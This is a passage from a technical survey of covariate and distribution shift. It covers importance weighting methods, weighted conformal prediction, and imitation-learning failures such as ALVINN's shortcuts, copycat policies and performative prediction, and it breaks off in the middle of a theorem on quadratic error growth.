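In *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026) trained models on eight real tasks, such as predicting flight delays and delivery times, with between 10,000 and about ten million examples. Most of the test sets came from a later period than the training data. More training data usually improved predictions on them. But when neural networks were tuned and their stopping points chosen using held-out data from the training period, more training data eventually made later predictions worse on several tasks, even as predictions for the training period kept improving. With validation data from nearer the test period, later predictions generally held steady or improved as the training data grew. Larger networks helped within the training period, but beyond a moderate size they brought little consistent gain outside it. These are natural shifts, so some of the damage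 may come from changes in p(y | x).

For inputs outside the source, flexibility is no help at all. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained small networks on y = x² for x between −3 and 3. All of them fitted this range almost exactly and left the curve just outside it, in ways that depended on the activation function (the nonlinear step inside each unit):

- With ReLU, which makes the whole network piecewise linear, the prediction continues along roughly 6x − 9. At x = 6 that gives 27, where the truth is 36.
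- With sigmoid units, which level off, the prediction flattened out at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other.
- With GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is standard in language models, the network returned about 1,100 at x = 200, where the truth is 40,000.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that ReLU networks become almost perfectly linear as soon as inputs leave the training range, and proved a version of this for very wide two-layer networks. Such networks extrapolate correctly if the true function is linear and the training data extend in every direction from the origin. Networks with high-dimensional inputs often behave differently. Rocha and colleagues cite work by Kang and colleagues on eight datasets, in which predictions drifted towards a constant as inputs became more unusual. This constant was roughly the best single guess for the training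 data.

Rocha and colleagues conclude that a model generalizes outside its training distribution only if it exactly reproduces the mechanism that generated the data. That seems too strong for shifts among inputs the training distribution covers, where a close approximation is good enough.

Scale has not removed the problem. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics* (2026) tested pretrained networks that predict how physical systems evolve, varying the strength of the dynamics and the complexity of the starting conditions. The models did not generalize consistently beyond the combinations in their training data, and how much worse they did depended on the equation and on which of the two had changed. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), larger classifiers did better under shift on satellite images and online comments, but on tissue images from different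 hospitals, a model did significantly better than one 5.5 times its size. The paper suggests overfitting as the cause.

Ge and colleagues argue that the well-specified case is increasingly relevant because large models are expressive enough to approximate almost any true relation. But their theorem also requires the source data to determine the parameters. A large enough ReLU network can follow x² as closely as one likes out to x = 6, but the same class also contains networks that match x² just as well up to 3 and take very different values beyond it. Data from [−3, 3] cannot distinguish between these networks.

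*Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) analyzes a case in which this harm can be calculated. A network with L layers receives worked examples of a linear relation in its input and has to predict the next output. If the inputs have the same covariance in every training task, the fully trained network has that covariance built into its weights. The formula for the loss implies that if the variance in some direction is then multiplied by c, that direction contributes an amount proportional to c(1 − c)^(2L). This contribution is zero at c = 1, and extra layers shrink it as long as c is less than 2. Above 2, extra layers increase it, and at c = 3 each one quadruples it. The remedy studied in the paper is to rotate the covariance at random between training tasks, so that the network has to learn a more general method instead of relying on one covariance.

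## Correcting the shift by reweighting the data

In the straight-line example, giving the source examples weights of 1/9 and 9 recovers the line that is best for the target. The same method works for any loss and any predictor, for a simple reason. Write L(x) for the expected loss of a predictor f at the input x. Under covariate shift, L(x) is the same in the source and the target, because y given x is. The target risk is therefore

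R_q(f) = ∫ q(x) L(x) dx = ∫ p(x) · [q(x) / p(x)] · L(x) dx = E[w(x) ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from p

The ratio w(x) = q(x)/p(x) is the importance weight of x. Averaging w(x) times the loss over source examples gives an unbiased estimate of the risk of f on the target, without target labels. For the source line in the example, the weighted source error is 0.9 × 1/9 × 0.039 + 0.1 × 9 × 0.285 = 0.260, which equals its error on the target.

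Dividing by p(x) requires the source to cover the target, which is the condition Bickel stated. Suppose a fifth of the target inputs were in [2, 3], where the source has none. The weighted average would leave out the loss on that fifth, so a predictor that failed badly there could still get an excellent score.

### What the weights cost

A weighted average depends mostly on the examples with large weights. If the losses have the same variance σ² around L(x) at every input, this noise gives a plain average of n losses a variance of σ²/n, and a weighted average a variance of σ² · E[w²]/n. The weighted average is then about as precise as a plain average of

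n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ² ≈ n / E[w²]

examples. This number is the effective sample size. (The approximation uses the fact that the weights average 1.) In the straight-line example the mean squared weight is 0.9 × 1/81 + 0.1 × 81 = 8.11, so 1,000 source examples are worth about 123. Only about 100 of them are in [1, 2], but these carry 90% of the total weight.

So weighting reduces bias but increases variance. With enough data, the fit approaches the right line even if the model is misspecified, but with a small sample it can be far off. Shimodaira's compromise is to raise every weight to a power λ between 0 and 1, which brings the weights closer to 1. The table shows the result for three powers, after adding noise of variance 1 to y. Errors are mean squared distances from the true curve on the target. The last two columns come from the large-sample variance formula that Zhang and colleagues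 derive for any power, so they are approximate.

| Power λ | Weights on [0, 1] and [1, 2] | Effective size of 1,000 examples | Line with unlimited data | Error with unlimited data | Error with 100 examples | Error with 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 1,000 | 1.615x − 0.436 | 0.260 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 1/2 | 1/3 and 3 | 360 | 2x − 0.667 | 0.089 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1/9 and 9 | 123 | 2.385x − 1.205 | 0.063 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

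Taking the square root of the weights removes 87% of the avoidable error and keeps almost three times the effective sample size of full weighting. It performs slightly better than full weighting with 100 examples and slightly worse with 1,000.

### Choosing how strongly to weight

The best power depends on the noise, the sample size and the degree of misspecification, which are usually unknown. In *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, Shimodaira chose the weights by minimizing an information criterion. Such criteria estimate the loss on new data as the training loss plus a penalty, because a model fits its training data better than new data.

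Cross-validation is an alternative that needs less theory about the model. It fits the model on part of the data, measures the loss on the rest, and repeats this with different splits. Covariate shift biases the resulting score. In their work on brain-computer interfaces, Sugiyama and colleagues remove this bias by multiplying each held-out loss by w(x). If one example is left out at a time, the model fitted to the other n − 1 doesn't depend on it, so the identity above applies, and the expected score is exactly the target risk of a model trained on n − 1 examples. The proof makes no assumption about the loss, the model or the fitting method.

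Weighted cross-validation can lead to much lower test error than ordinary cross-validation. Sugiyama and colleagues fitted straight lines to 150 noisy points from a wavy curve, with source inputs centred at 1 and target inputs centred at 2, and chose the power λ from eleven values between 0 and 1. Over 1,000 repetitions, the average test error was 0.356 when they chose λ by ordinary cross-validation and 0.077 when they used the weighted version. Choosing λ by the test error itself would have given 0.069.

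Zhang and colleagues fit the model with many powers and average the fitted coefficients instead of choosing a single power. They set the proportions using a criterion that estimates the target error. They assume squared loss, a model linear in its coefficients, and a bounded density ratio. Under these assumptions, if the model is misspecified, the average does as well in large samples as the best possible mixture of the candidates. If the model is correct, a version with a growing penalty puts nearly all its weight on powers close to zero, as it should.

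They also tried the method on American birth records, using 50 to 200 labelled records from 2016 to predict birth weights in 2024. At every sample size, the averaged model had the smallest average gap to the best method, and full weighting did worse than no weighting. Capping the largest 10% of the weights barely helped. With 200 records, though, the choice of method hardly mattered, because all of them were on average within about 0.001 squared kilograms of the best.

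### Estimating the ratio

All this assumes that w(x) is known, but usually the analyst has only a sample of inputs from the source and another from the target. It is better to estimate the density ratio directly than to estimate the two densities and divide. Density estimation is hard when inputs have many dimensions, and where the source is sparse, dividing can turn a small error in the estimate of p(x) into a huge error in the weight.

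Kernel mean matching, from Huang, Smola and colleagues (2006), in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data*, looks for weights that make the source sample resemble the target sample on average. In the straight-line example, good weights have to raise the source average of x from 0.6 to 1.4 and the average of x² from 0.533 to 2.133. A kernel, which is a function that measures the similarity of two inputs, makes it possible to match a very large set of such averages at once. With feature vectors Φ(x), m source inputs xᵢ and m′ target inputs x′ⱼ, the method minimizes

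‖ (1/m) Σ βᵢ Φ(xᵢ) − (1/m′) Σ Φ(x′ⱼ) ‖

over weights βᵢ that lie between 0 and a cap B and average about 1. With a rich enough kernel and unlimited data, the solution is exactly the density ratio. With limited data, Huang and colleagues bound the gap between the two averages, even for the true weights, by a quantity proportional to √(B²/m + 1/m′). When the largest weight is 9, the bound treats the source sample as if it were 81 times smaller.

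In one set of 23 benchmark experiments, kernel mean matching always beat unweighted training, including in some experiments where selection depended on the label, which violates the covariate shift assumption. In a toy regression, it even beat weighting by the true density ratio. This can happen because weights fitted to the actual sample can compensate for chance imbalances that the true ratio can't correct.

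The kernel's width matters a great deal, however, and kernel mean matching gives no obvious way to choose it, because it produces weights only at the source inputs and no function to test on held-out ones. The Kullback-Leibler importance estimation procedure, or KLIEP, does produce a function. Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues, in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, build ŵ(x) as a sum of Gaussian bumps centred on target inputs, with non-negative heights. They choose the heights to

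maximize Σ log ŵ(x′ⱼ) over the target inputs, subject to an average of ŵ(xᵢ) = 1 over the source inputs

Maximizing the objective makes the weights large where the target inputs are, and the constraint keeps them from being large everywhere. Together they bring ŵ(x)p(x), the implied estimate of the target density, as close as possible to q(x) in Kullback-Leibler divergence. One can choose the width of the bumps without labels, by holding out some target inputs and checking how large log ŵ is on them.

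On nine benchmark tasks with 100 training examples each, models trained with KLIEP weights had on average 6% less error than unweighted ones. Estimating the two densities separately gave 7% more error than no weighting. Kernel mean matching gave between 2% less and 20% more error, depending on the kernel width. These figures are hard to reconcile with the uniformly favorable results in Huang and colleagues' experiments, and they suggest that careless weighting can easily increase error.

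A third approach needs only an ordinary classifier. Pool n_S source inputs with n_T target inputs and train the classifier to estimate c(x), the probability that an input x came from the target. By Bayes' rule, c(x)/(1 − c(x)) is n_T q(x) / (n_S p(x)), so

w(x) = (n_S / n_T) · c(x) / (1 − c(x))

With equal numbers of training and test inputs in the straight-line example, the classifier should output 0.9 on [1, 2], which gives a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9. Its probabilities have to be accurate, because an output of 0.95 would also be above one half but would give a weight of 19.

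### Heavy weights and many dimensions

Weighting can fail even when the ratio is known exactly. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, describe simple cases where this happens and prove bounds on the error of weighted learning. The bounds cover bounded weights and, more usefully, unbounded weights with a finite second moment E[w²]. The logarithm of E[w²] is a Rényi divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. In the simplest case, a single fixed predictor with losses between 0 and 1, the weighted loss has variance at most E[w²], so the error of the weighted average is typically no larger than about √(E[w²]/n).

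E[w²] can be infinite even when the source covers every possible input. For example, suppose the source is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the target is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Then E[w²] = 1/(σ√(2 − σ²)) if σ² is below 2, and it is infinite otherwise. A target standard deviation of 1.5 is therefore large enough to make E[w²] infinite.

If the width stays the same and the mean moves by a distance a, E[w²] = exp(a²), which is 2.7 for a = 1, 55 for a = 2 and about 8,100 for a = 3. In Ge and colleagues' linear regression, maximum likelihood could compensate for a shift of 10 with eleven times as many source examples. Weighting doesn't require the model to be correct that far from the source data, but the same shift gives a mean squared weight of e^100, so no realistic dataset would have a useful effective sample size.

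Small shifts add up too. If each of 100 independent inputs moves by half a standard deviation, then a² = 25 and E[w²] is about 7 × 10¹⁰. (Reinforcement learning meets the same problem when it multiplies weights over many steps.)

Liu and colleagues deal with ratios that are unbounded but whose moments are finite up to some order above 2. One of their examples has a source that is uniform on [0, 1] and a target with density −log x, so that the ratio grows without limit as x approaches 0. They first estimate a relative ratio, which compares the target with a mixture of source and target:

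φ(x) = q(x) / [(1 − α)p(x) + αq(x)]

The ratio φ(x) never exceeds 1/α, so standard methods can estimate it. The estimate is then capped slightly below 1/α and converted back to a weight with w = (1 − α)φ/(1 − αφ). The cap is essential because small errors in φ near 1/α cause large errors in w. Weights computed from a classifier's output c(x) are equally sensitive near its upper limit, since φ(x) = 2c(x) when α = 1/2 and the samples are of equal size. If φ is also smooth, and the number of unlabelled inputs grows as a suitable power of the number of labelled ones, regression with these weights learns at close to the best possible rate for a range of smoothness levels. More unlabelled data widens this range.

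Truncation does not address input features that shift but have no bearing on y. If hospitals number their patients differently, the weights will correct for the numbering, which reduces the effective sample size even though the numbering has no influence on the diagnosis. In *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) therefore learn a short summary R(x) of the input, estimate the ratio between the source and target distributions of R(x), and then fit a weighted predictor to the summaries. The method relies on R(x) being sufficient, meaning that once R(x) is known, the rest of x provides no further information about y.

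Under this assumption, the weight for a summary is the average of the original weights over all source inputs that share it. The averaging removes variation unrelated to y and leaves the target risk of any predictor that uses R(x) unchanged. Jiao and colleagues calculate the gain in a model where only one input matters. The inputs are uniform on [0, 1] in the source, and input j has density 1 + τⱼ(2xⱼ − 1) in the target. Each irrelevant input multiplies the main term of the excess risk by 1 + τⱼ²/3 under ordinary weighting, but has no effect on that term when the weights depend only on the summary. Twenty irrelevant inputs with τⱼ = 0.9 would make the term about 119 times larger under ordinary weighting. The ratio is also easier to estimate from the summary, because the guaranteed learning rate depends on the summary's dimension rather than the whole input's.

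In experiments on six datasets, weighting the summaries improved accuracy by 1.6 to 11.4 percentage points over using the same summaries without weights. Computing the weights from the full inputs instead was less reliable, and on one dataset it was worse than no weighting. But pretraining mattered more than the choice of weights. With a network already pretrained on a large image collection, training without adaptation beat the new method on three of the four targets in a dataset of object photographs from four sources. With photographs from Amazon as the target, training without adaptation scored 95.8% and the new method scored 85.9%. Jiao and colleagues also note that differences between these four sources need not be covariate shift.

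### Combining weights with predicted labels

A different way to use unlabelled target inputs is to fill in the missing labels with the predictions of a preliminary model g, and train on those. The result is then only as good as g. Doubly robust estimation combines this with weighting. For squared loss, with n labelled source examples, m target inputs and an estimated ratio ŵ, the method analyzed by Lee and Ma chooses f to minimize

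(1/n) Σ ŵ(xᵢ) [(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² − (g(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ))²] + (1/m) Σ (g(x′ⱼ) − f(x′ⱼ))²

The last sum treats the predictions of g as target labels, and the weighted sum uses real labels to correct for the errors of g. Only one of ŵ and g needs to be accurate. If ŵ is exactly right, the two terms containing g cancel in expectation, which leaves the ordinary weighted risk. If g is exactly right, the expected value of the square bracket is the variance of the noise in y, whatever f is, so errors in ŵ don't affect the choice of f.

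When neither is exact, Lee and Ma bound the excess target risk by four times the product of the two errors, plus terms that shrink as the samples grow. If both errors fall as n^(−1/4), their product falls faster, as n^(−1/2). For parametric models, Lee and Ma prove that the excess risk can fall as fast as 1/n.

These guarantees assume that outcomes and both preliminary estimates are bounded, and that the model class contains the true relation. The last assumption limits their value, because Ge and colleagues showed that plain maximum likelihood is already close to optimal for correct parametric models. Double robustness is most appealing in practice for misspecified models, which these bounds don't cover.

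### Networks that fit all their training data

Importance weights determine which errors matter most when a model can't avoid them all. A large neural network can often fit every training example exactly. Every squared error is then zero, as is any weighted sum of them, so the weights no longer distinguish one perfect fit from another.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found across a range of networks and datasets that the weights affected what a network learned early in training. The effect faded over further passes through the data as long as the network could separate the training classes. L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, and batch normalization restored some of the effect, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton were uneasy about relying on L2 regularization, since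 there is no clear reason why adjusting a penalty on parameter size should produce the right amount of weighting.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain the finding through the implicit bias of gradient descent, its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. The simplest case is a linear classifier. When a straight boundary can separate the classes, training with log loss gradually moves the classifier's boundary towards the one with the largest margin, or distance to the nearest examples. That largest-margin boundary depends on where the examples are and not on their weights.

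*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the comparison. On separable data the boundaries converged to the largest-margin one, but on inseparable data a linear model kept favouring the more heavily weighted class to the end of training. With deep networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, weights again had a clear effect with L2 regularization but not with dropout. These experiments weighted examples by class, so they test the mechanism but not how much it matters under covariate shift.

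The objection is sound, but it fits earlier work quite well. In *Covariate shift and local learning by distribution matching*, Gretton, Smola and colleagues (2009) had found that reweighting helps most, and most consistently, when the model is simpler than the data suggest. The objection also doesn't apply to every use of a network. Jiao and colleagues trained small weighted networks on their summaries for 200 passes through the data, and these still did better than the unweighted ones. Weights also keep their full effect in evaluation, because a network that has memorized its training data still makes errors on held-out examples. Weighted cross-validation can therefore help choose between networks even when weighted training would not change them.

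### Error bars under covariate shift

Weights can also correct a predictor's error bars. Conformal prediction puts an interval around the output of any predictor, however poor. It sets aside some labelled examples for calibration and computes the absolute error, |y − f(x)|, on each. For 90% intervals, it takes roughly the 90th percentile of these errors and extends the interval by that amount on either side of each new prediction. If the new example comes from the same distribution as the calibration examples, its error is equally likely to have any rank among theirs, so the interval contains the true value at least 90% of the time.

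This argument fails under covariate shift. In the noiseless straight-line example, 90% of the source line's errors on source data are below 0.34, but intervals of ±0.34 around the line would contain the true value for only 59% of target inputs.

Weighted conformal prediction replaces the ordinary percentile of the calibration errors with a weighted one, in which each error counts in proportion to w(x). Zhang and colleagues trace the method to 2019 work by Tibshirani and others. In the example, it widens the intervals to ±0.95, so that they contain the true value for 90% of the target. The guarantee is an average over the target, so coverage is not 90% at every input. The intervals always contain the true value on [0, 1], where the line is off by at most 0.44, but miss it about one time in nine on [1, 2].

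With exact weights, the guarantee holds for any sample size and any predictor, even a misspecified one. This requires the method to include the new input with its own weight and an error of infinity, since its true error is unknown. With 1,000 calibration examples, including it makes almost no difference. With 20 examples in the typical proportions, the calibration weights add up to 20 and a new input in [1, 2] adds 9, so the infinite error has 31% of the total weight. The weighted 90th percentile is therefore infinite, and so is the interval. The method needs at least 81 calibration examples in those proportions to give a finite interval there. When the weights are estimated, the coverage is only approximately 90%, and the approximation is worst when the estimated ratio is badly wrong.

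## When a predictor's own actions change its inputs

The weighting methods need a sample of target inputs. A hospital can supply its patients' ages before anyone trains a model for it, but nobody can collect the images a driving policy will receive in advance, because they depend on how the policy drives.

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, use the term "feedback-driven covariate shift" for covariate shift caused by a predictor's own earlier outputs. In behaviour cloning, the source distribution is d_π⋆, the states the expert visits, and the target distribution is d_π, the states the learner visits. This is covariate shift by the usual definition because the distribution of the expert's action in a given state, π⋆(a | s), is the same in both cases. For example, what an expert driver would do on the shoulder of a road doesn't depend on who steered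 the car there.

The difference is that the target moves whenever the policy changes. On the toy road, the cloned policy misreads one centre image in ten and spends 14% of its four steps outside the centre. If more training cut its misreadings to one in a hundred, that share would fall to 1.5%, and importance weights computed for the old policy would be wrong for the new one. Spencer and colleagues call this a chicken-or-egg problem: correcting the shift takes samples from the target distribution, which doesn't exist until there is a policy. (On the toy road no weights would help anyway, because the expert never visits the shoulder.)

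The moving target also makes the learner's objective, its expected loss over d_π, hard to minimize. As Ross and colleagues point out, this objective can be non-convex even if the loss in every single state is convex in π. Suppose a policy goes right in the centre with probability θ, otherwise goes straight there, and always goes straight on the shoulder. Its expected disagreement with the expert is θ in the centre and 1 on the shoulder, and both are straight lines in θ. Over the first two steps of a drive, the expected number of disagreements is

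θ + (1 − θ) · θ + θ · 1 = 3θ − θ²

which curves downwards. The minimum at θ = 0 is still easy to find here, but with the many weights of a neural network this kind of curvature can produce poor local minima. How a small change to a weight affects the later states also depends on the transition rule, which the learner usually doesn't know.

### An early case: ALVINN

Dean Pomerleau encountered the problem in the late 1980s at Carnegie Mellon University, while building ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevy van. *ALVINN* describes the first version, which learned from 1,200 simulated road images and drove the van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through woods. The simulator could place the van anywhere on the road and at any angle, so the training set included many views from bad positions. Pomerleau was already considering training the network on a human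 driver instead, and warned that it would then need examples of returning to the road centre after a mistake.

Simulation was slow, and a network trained on roads that were too straight handled a sharp curve poorly. Pomerleau therefore switched to training the network live while a person drove. The person kept to the middle of the road, so the camera never recorded the van returning to the middle after drifting. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau solved this by making 14 altered copies of each image, as if the van were up to 1.25 metres to one side and pointed up to 6 degrees off course. He labelled each copy using a simple formula that steered the van towards the point the driver was heading for.

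Training on a long straight stretch could also make the network forget how to take curves. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a buffer of 200 images meant to prevent this. Each new batch of 15 images replaced the ten on which the network did best and five random ones. After about five minutes of training on a person's driving at 4 miles per hour, the network could drive the van at its top speed of 20 miles per hour, including on parts of the road it had not been trained on.

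Pomerleau changed the source distribution to cover his guess at the target distribution. Guessing is fairly easy for lane following, because the van can only be slightly too far to one side or pointed slightly the wrong way, and geometry gives the right correction. It is much harder to invent the images and correct responses for a car that has misjudged a gap in traffic.

ALVINN also showed how a network can learn the wrong cue. One network trained on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on the right relied heavily on the ditch to decide where to steer. When it drove the other way, with the ditch on its left, it swerved from side to side.

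The 1988 version also had a weakness because it received one of its own outputs as an input for the next image. This output indicated whether the road was lighter or darker than its surroundings. The answer rarely changes from one image to the next, so the network could have learned simply to copy it. Pomerleau fed random values into that input early in training to prevent this, and later removed the input because the network drove well without it.

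### Copying the previous action

A policy is much more likely to learn the same shortcut when its input reveals the driver's previous action. Suppose a policy makes ten decisions a second, and the human driver switches between accelerator and brake once every ten seconds on average. A policy that just repeats the previous action will be right on 99% of steps in held-out recordings. On the road it will never switch, so if it starts with the brake on, it will keep braking indefinitely.

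Few real policies simply copy their previous action, but those that rely heavily on it have a milder form of the problem. If such a policy brakes once by mistake, its next input includes the braking, so it brakes again. This is called latching, or the copycat problem. Spencer and colleagues trace reports of it back to 2006, first for steering and later for braking and acceleration. It can occur even when the previous action is not an explicit input, because a car's speed or a few past frames can reveal that action.

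Ranking policies by their performance on held-out data can therefore put them in the wrong order. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues in the game Grand Theft Auto V. It compared two networks of the same design, only one of which received the car's past positions.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
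| Perplexity on held-out data (lower is better) | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

### Causal confusion or covariate shift

De Haan and colleagues attribute such failures to a mistake about causes, which they call causal misidentification. In their example, a car's dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on images that include the dashboard can predict braking from the light and get a low training loss, but when it drives, it brakes only if it is already braking. The same network trained with the dashboard covered has to predict braking from the presence of a pedestrian instead, and it drives well.

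Braking turns on the light, and a human driver would ignore it if somebody switched it on by hand. In the recordings, though, the light is correlated with the driver's next action, because the previous state and action influence both the light and the situation the driver now faces. De Haan and colleagues call the previous state and action a confounder. When the learner drives, the light is no longer correlated with the right action, but the pedestrian's presence still is. A policy that relies only on the true causes of the expert's actions should therefore still work after the shift.

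The experiments tested this on two control tasks and three Atari games by comparing policies trained with and without the previous action in the input. In the games, the previous action appeared as a small number in a corner of the screen. All the policies reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations. The policies given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, they had a lower held-out loss than the others but also a lower score.

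Recordings alone may not show which inputs are causes. A standard test measures how much information an input carries about the expert's action beyond what the previous state and action provide. In MountainCar, a task in which a weak car has to get up a hill, the expert responds to the car's position and speed. But these follow exactly from the previous position, speed and action, so they add almost no information. The test gave 0.013 and 0.019 bits for these two causes, and 0.027 bits for the irrelevant input.

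De Haan and colleagues therefore trained a network that can work with any subset of its inputs. They found the right subset either by letting the network act using different subsets and comparing its scores, or by asking the expert about states where different subsets led to different actions. On MountainCar and a simulated hopping robot, a few tens of trial runs were enough.

Spencer and colleagues reply that there is no confounder in these experiments. Confounding means that the observed association between state and action differs from the one a controlled experiment would find, and they see no source for such a difference when every variable is observed. Cloning then recovers the expert's policy, given unlimited data that include every state and a model class that contains the expert. They attribute the problem to feedback combined with either too little data or a misspecified model.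 The learner makes few errors, mostly where the previous action is misleading, but each error makes the next input misleading too.

The braking example fits this account quite well. Whenever the expert starts to brake, the recording shows a pedestrian and no light, and whenever the expert releases the brake, it shows a light and a clear road. These moments distinguish the two rules, but they make up only about 1% of the data. A model that is too crude or has too little data can therefore learn the wrong rule, while a flexible model with enough data should learn the right one.

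Spencer and colleagues also found that plain cloning did well on common benchmarks. With 25 demonstrations, it matched the expert exactly on CartPole, a pole-balancing task, and scored 3,258 on the hopping robot against the expert's 3,554. It did worst on a four-legged robot, scoring 3,353 against the expert's 4,186. When they repeated de Haan and colleagues' experiments with stronger optimization and other model classes, they report, those also gave reasonable results.

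The two sides disagree less than their different terms make it seem. De Haan and colleagues describe misidentification as an effect of distributional shift and harmless without it, and in some of their own tasks more demonstrations closed the gap. They also tested their remedy only in fairly simple synthetic settings. Spencer and colleagues accept that a hidden confounder would make cloning fail even with unlimited data. They also accept that searching for causes can require far fewer expert answers than DAgger, in which the expert labels states the learner visits.

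Spencer and colleagues seem to be right about the diagnosis. But their guarantee requires the expert's data to include every state, and data from an expert who never leaves the centre of the road won't. An assumption about what causes the expert's actions can make up for missing data. If we know that the expert reacts to pedestrians and not to lights, we know what to do even for combinations of the two that never occur in the recordings.

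Recent work on robots also suggests that limited coverage is a problem. In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies on tasks that need memory, such as entering a seven-digit password on buttons that change places between attempts. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so demonstrations cover only a tiny part of them. In one experiment, the researchers trained the network to keep count of the buttons pressed so far, which the task requires. The count became more accurate on new expert recordings, but on the policy's own attempts its accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the success rate fell from 56% to 19%. Replacing the full history with a few key moments, such as each button press, helped because clumsy and smooth attempts then give the policy similar inputs.

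Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, don't think the name matters much and regard the problem as a persistent hazard of imitation learning under either one. They add a case that they say no amount of data can fix. A small network learns to correct a large, frozen robot policy from moments when a human takes over, so its label is the human's action minus the policy's. If the small network also receives the policy's action as an input, it can cancel that action exactly, and must then predict the human's whole action by itself. Guo and colleagues prove that this task is equivalent to ordinary behaviour cloning.

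That is a real defect, but "no amount of data" seems too strong. Cloning the human would work with enough data and a large enough network. It fails here because the network is small and has only a handful of takeovers to learn from, which is close to Spencer and colleagues' explanation. Guo and colleagues address this by withholding the policy's action from the small network. With two hours of human data, their system raised success at plugging a connector into a socket from 10% to 53%.

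### When the expert sees more than the learner

More data doesn't help if the expert acts on something the learner can't observe. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) shows why with a game in which one of five levers is correct for the whole episode. The expert can see which one and usually pulls it. The learner can't see this, but after each pull it is told, sometimes wrongly, whether that lever was correct.

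Say the expert pulls the correct lever 90% of the time and the signal is right 70% of the time. The learner starts by pulling lever 1 at random, and the signal says it was wrong. In the expert's recordings, a first pull of lever 1 followed by a bad signal means that lever 1 is correct with probability

0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.025 × 0.7) ≈ 79%

because the expert seldom pulls a wrong lever. A learner cloned from unlimited recordings will therefore most likely pull lever 1 again. But its own first pull was random and carries no information, so the true probability is 0.3 / (0.3 + 4 × 0.7), or about 10%. Each further pull then counts as more expert testimony. It multiplies the odds of lever 1 against any given rival by 36, while a bad signal divides them by only 2.3.

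Swamy and colleagues found that where cloning failed, the learner kept pulling the lever it had tried first and was right in only a fifth of episodes, even after 2,000 steps of feedback. Cloning worked over a wider range of signal noise when the expert made more mistakes, because each pull was then weaker evidence about which lever was correct. A learner that treated its own past pulls as uninformative matched the expert whenever the signal carried any information.

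Swamy and colleagues call this covariate shift, but the strict definition requires p(y | x) to stay the same, and here it changes along with the inputs. Given the same history, lever 1 has a 79% chance of being correct in the recordings and a 10% chance in use, so the expert's likely action given the learner's input is different. If the input included the correct lever, only the input distribution would change. Leaving that variable out of x turns covariate shift into a change in p(y | x), as leaving out the patients' ages did in the example of the two hospitals.

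### Forecasts that change the population

Feedback also occurs when a predictor only makes forecasts, if people act on them. *Performative Prediction* (2020) models this with a distribution D(θ), which describes the population after someone deploys a model with parameters θ. The aim is to minimize

E[ℓ(z, θ)], with z = (x, y) drawn from D(θ)

As in imitation, the model appears both in the loss and in the distribution. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that if we retrain the model on the new data and deploy it, the distribution shifts again. Suppose a navigation app forecasts θ minutes for a road, and drivers react so that the trip takes 40 − θ/2 minutes. A forecast of 40 leads to trips of 20 minutes, a new forecast of 20 leads to trips of 30, and the next two rounds lead to trips of 25 and 27.5. Repeated retraining converges to a forecast of about 26.7 minutes, which matches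 the trip time it produces. If drivers reacted more than twice as strongly, each retraining would make the error larger.

This example isn't covariate shift, because the travel time changes for the same road at the same hour. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives a medical example of each kind. A system that sorts arriving patients by urgency may change who comes to the hospital without changing the relation between symptoms and conditions, which is covariate shift. A model that predicts which patients will have to return to hospital can instead change the relation between features and outcome. If staff give extra care to the patients it flags, fewer of them return, and the model's forecasts become too pessimistic because staff acted on them. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) shows that this can happen even when the distribution of the inputs doesn't change.

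In imitation learning, the label is the action the expert would take, and the learner's actions can't change it as long as the input includes everything the expert responds to. A forecast's label, however, is an event that the forecast may help cause or prevent.

Inputs can also change for outside reasons while the predictor's own actions are changing them. A hospital's patients may be getting older while its model changes how staff treat them. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) extend the theory to such mixtures and work out when repeated retraining can keep up with both kinds of change.

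## Why errors can grow with the square of the horizon

The cloned policy on the toy road took the wrong action on a tenth of its steps in the centre and incurred a cost of 0.29 over a four-step drive. A longer drive has more steps on which the first mistake can happen, and more steps left afterwards on which that mistake can add to the cost. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the extra cost can therefore grow with the square of the horizon.

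Ross and colleagues state the theorem as follows. Let ε be the probability that a policy π disagrees with the expert in a state drawn from d_π⋆, the expert's state distribution. If the cost of each step lies between 0 and 1, then

J(π) ≤ J(π⋆) + T²ε

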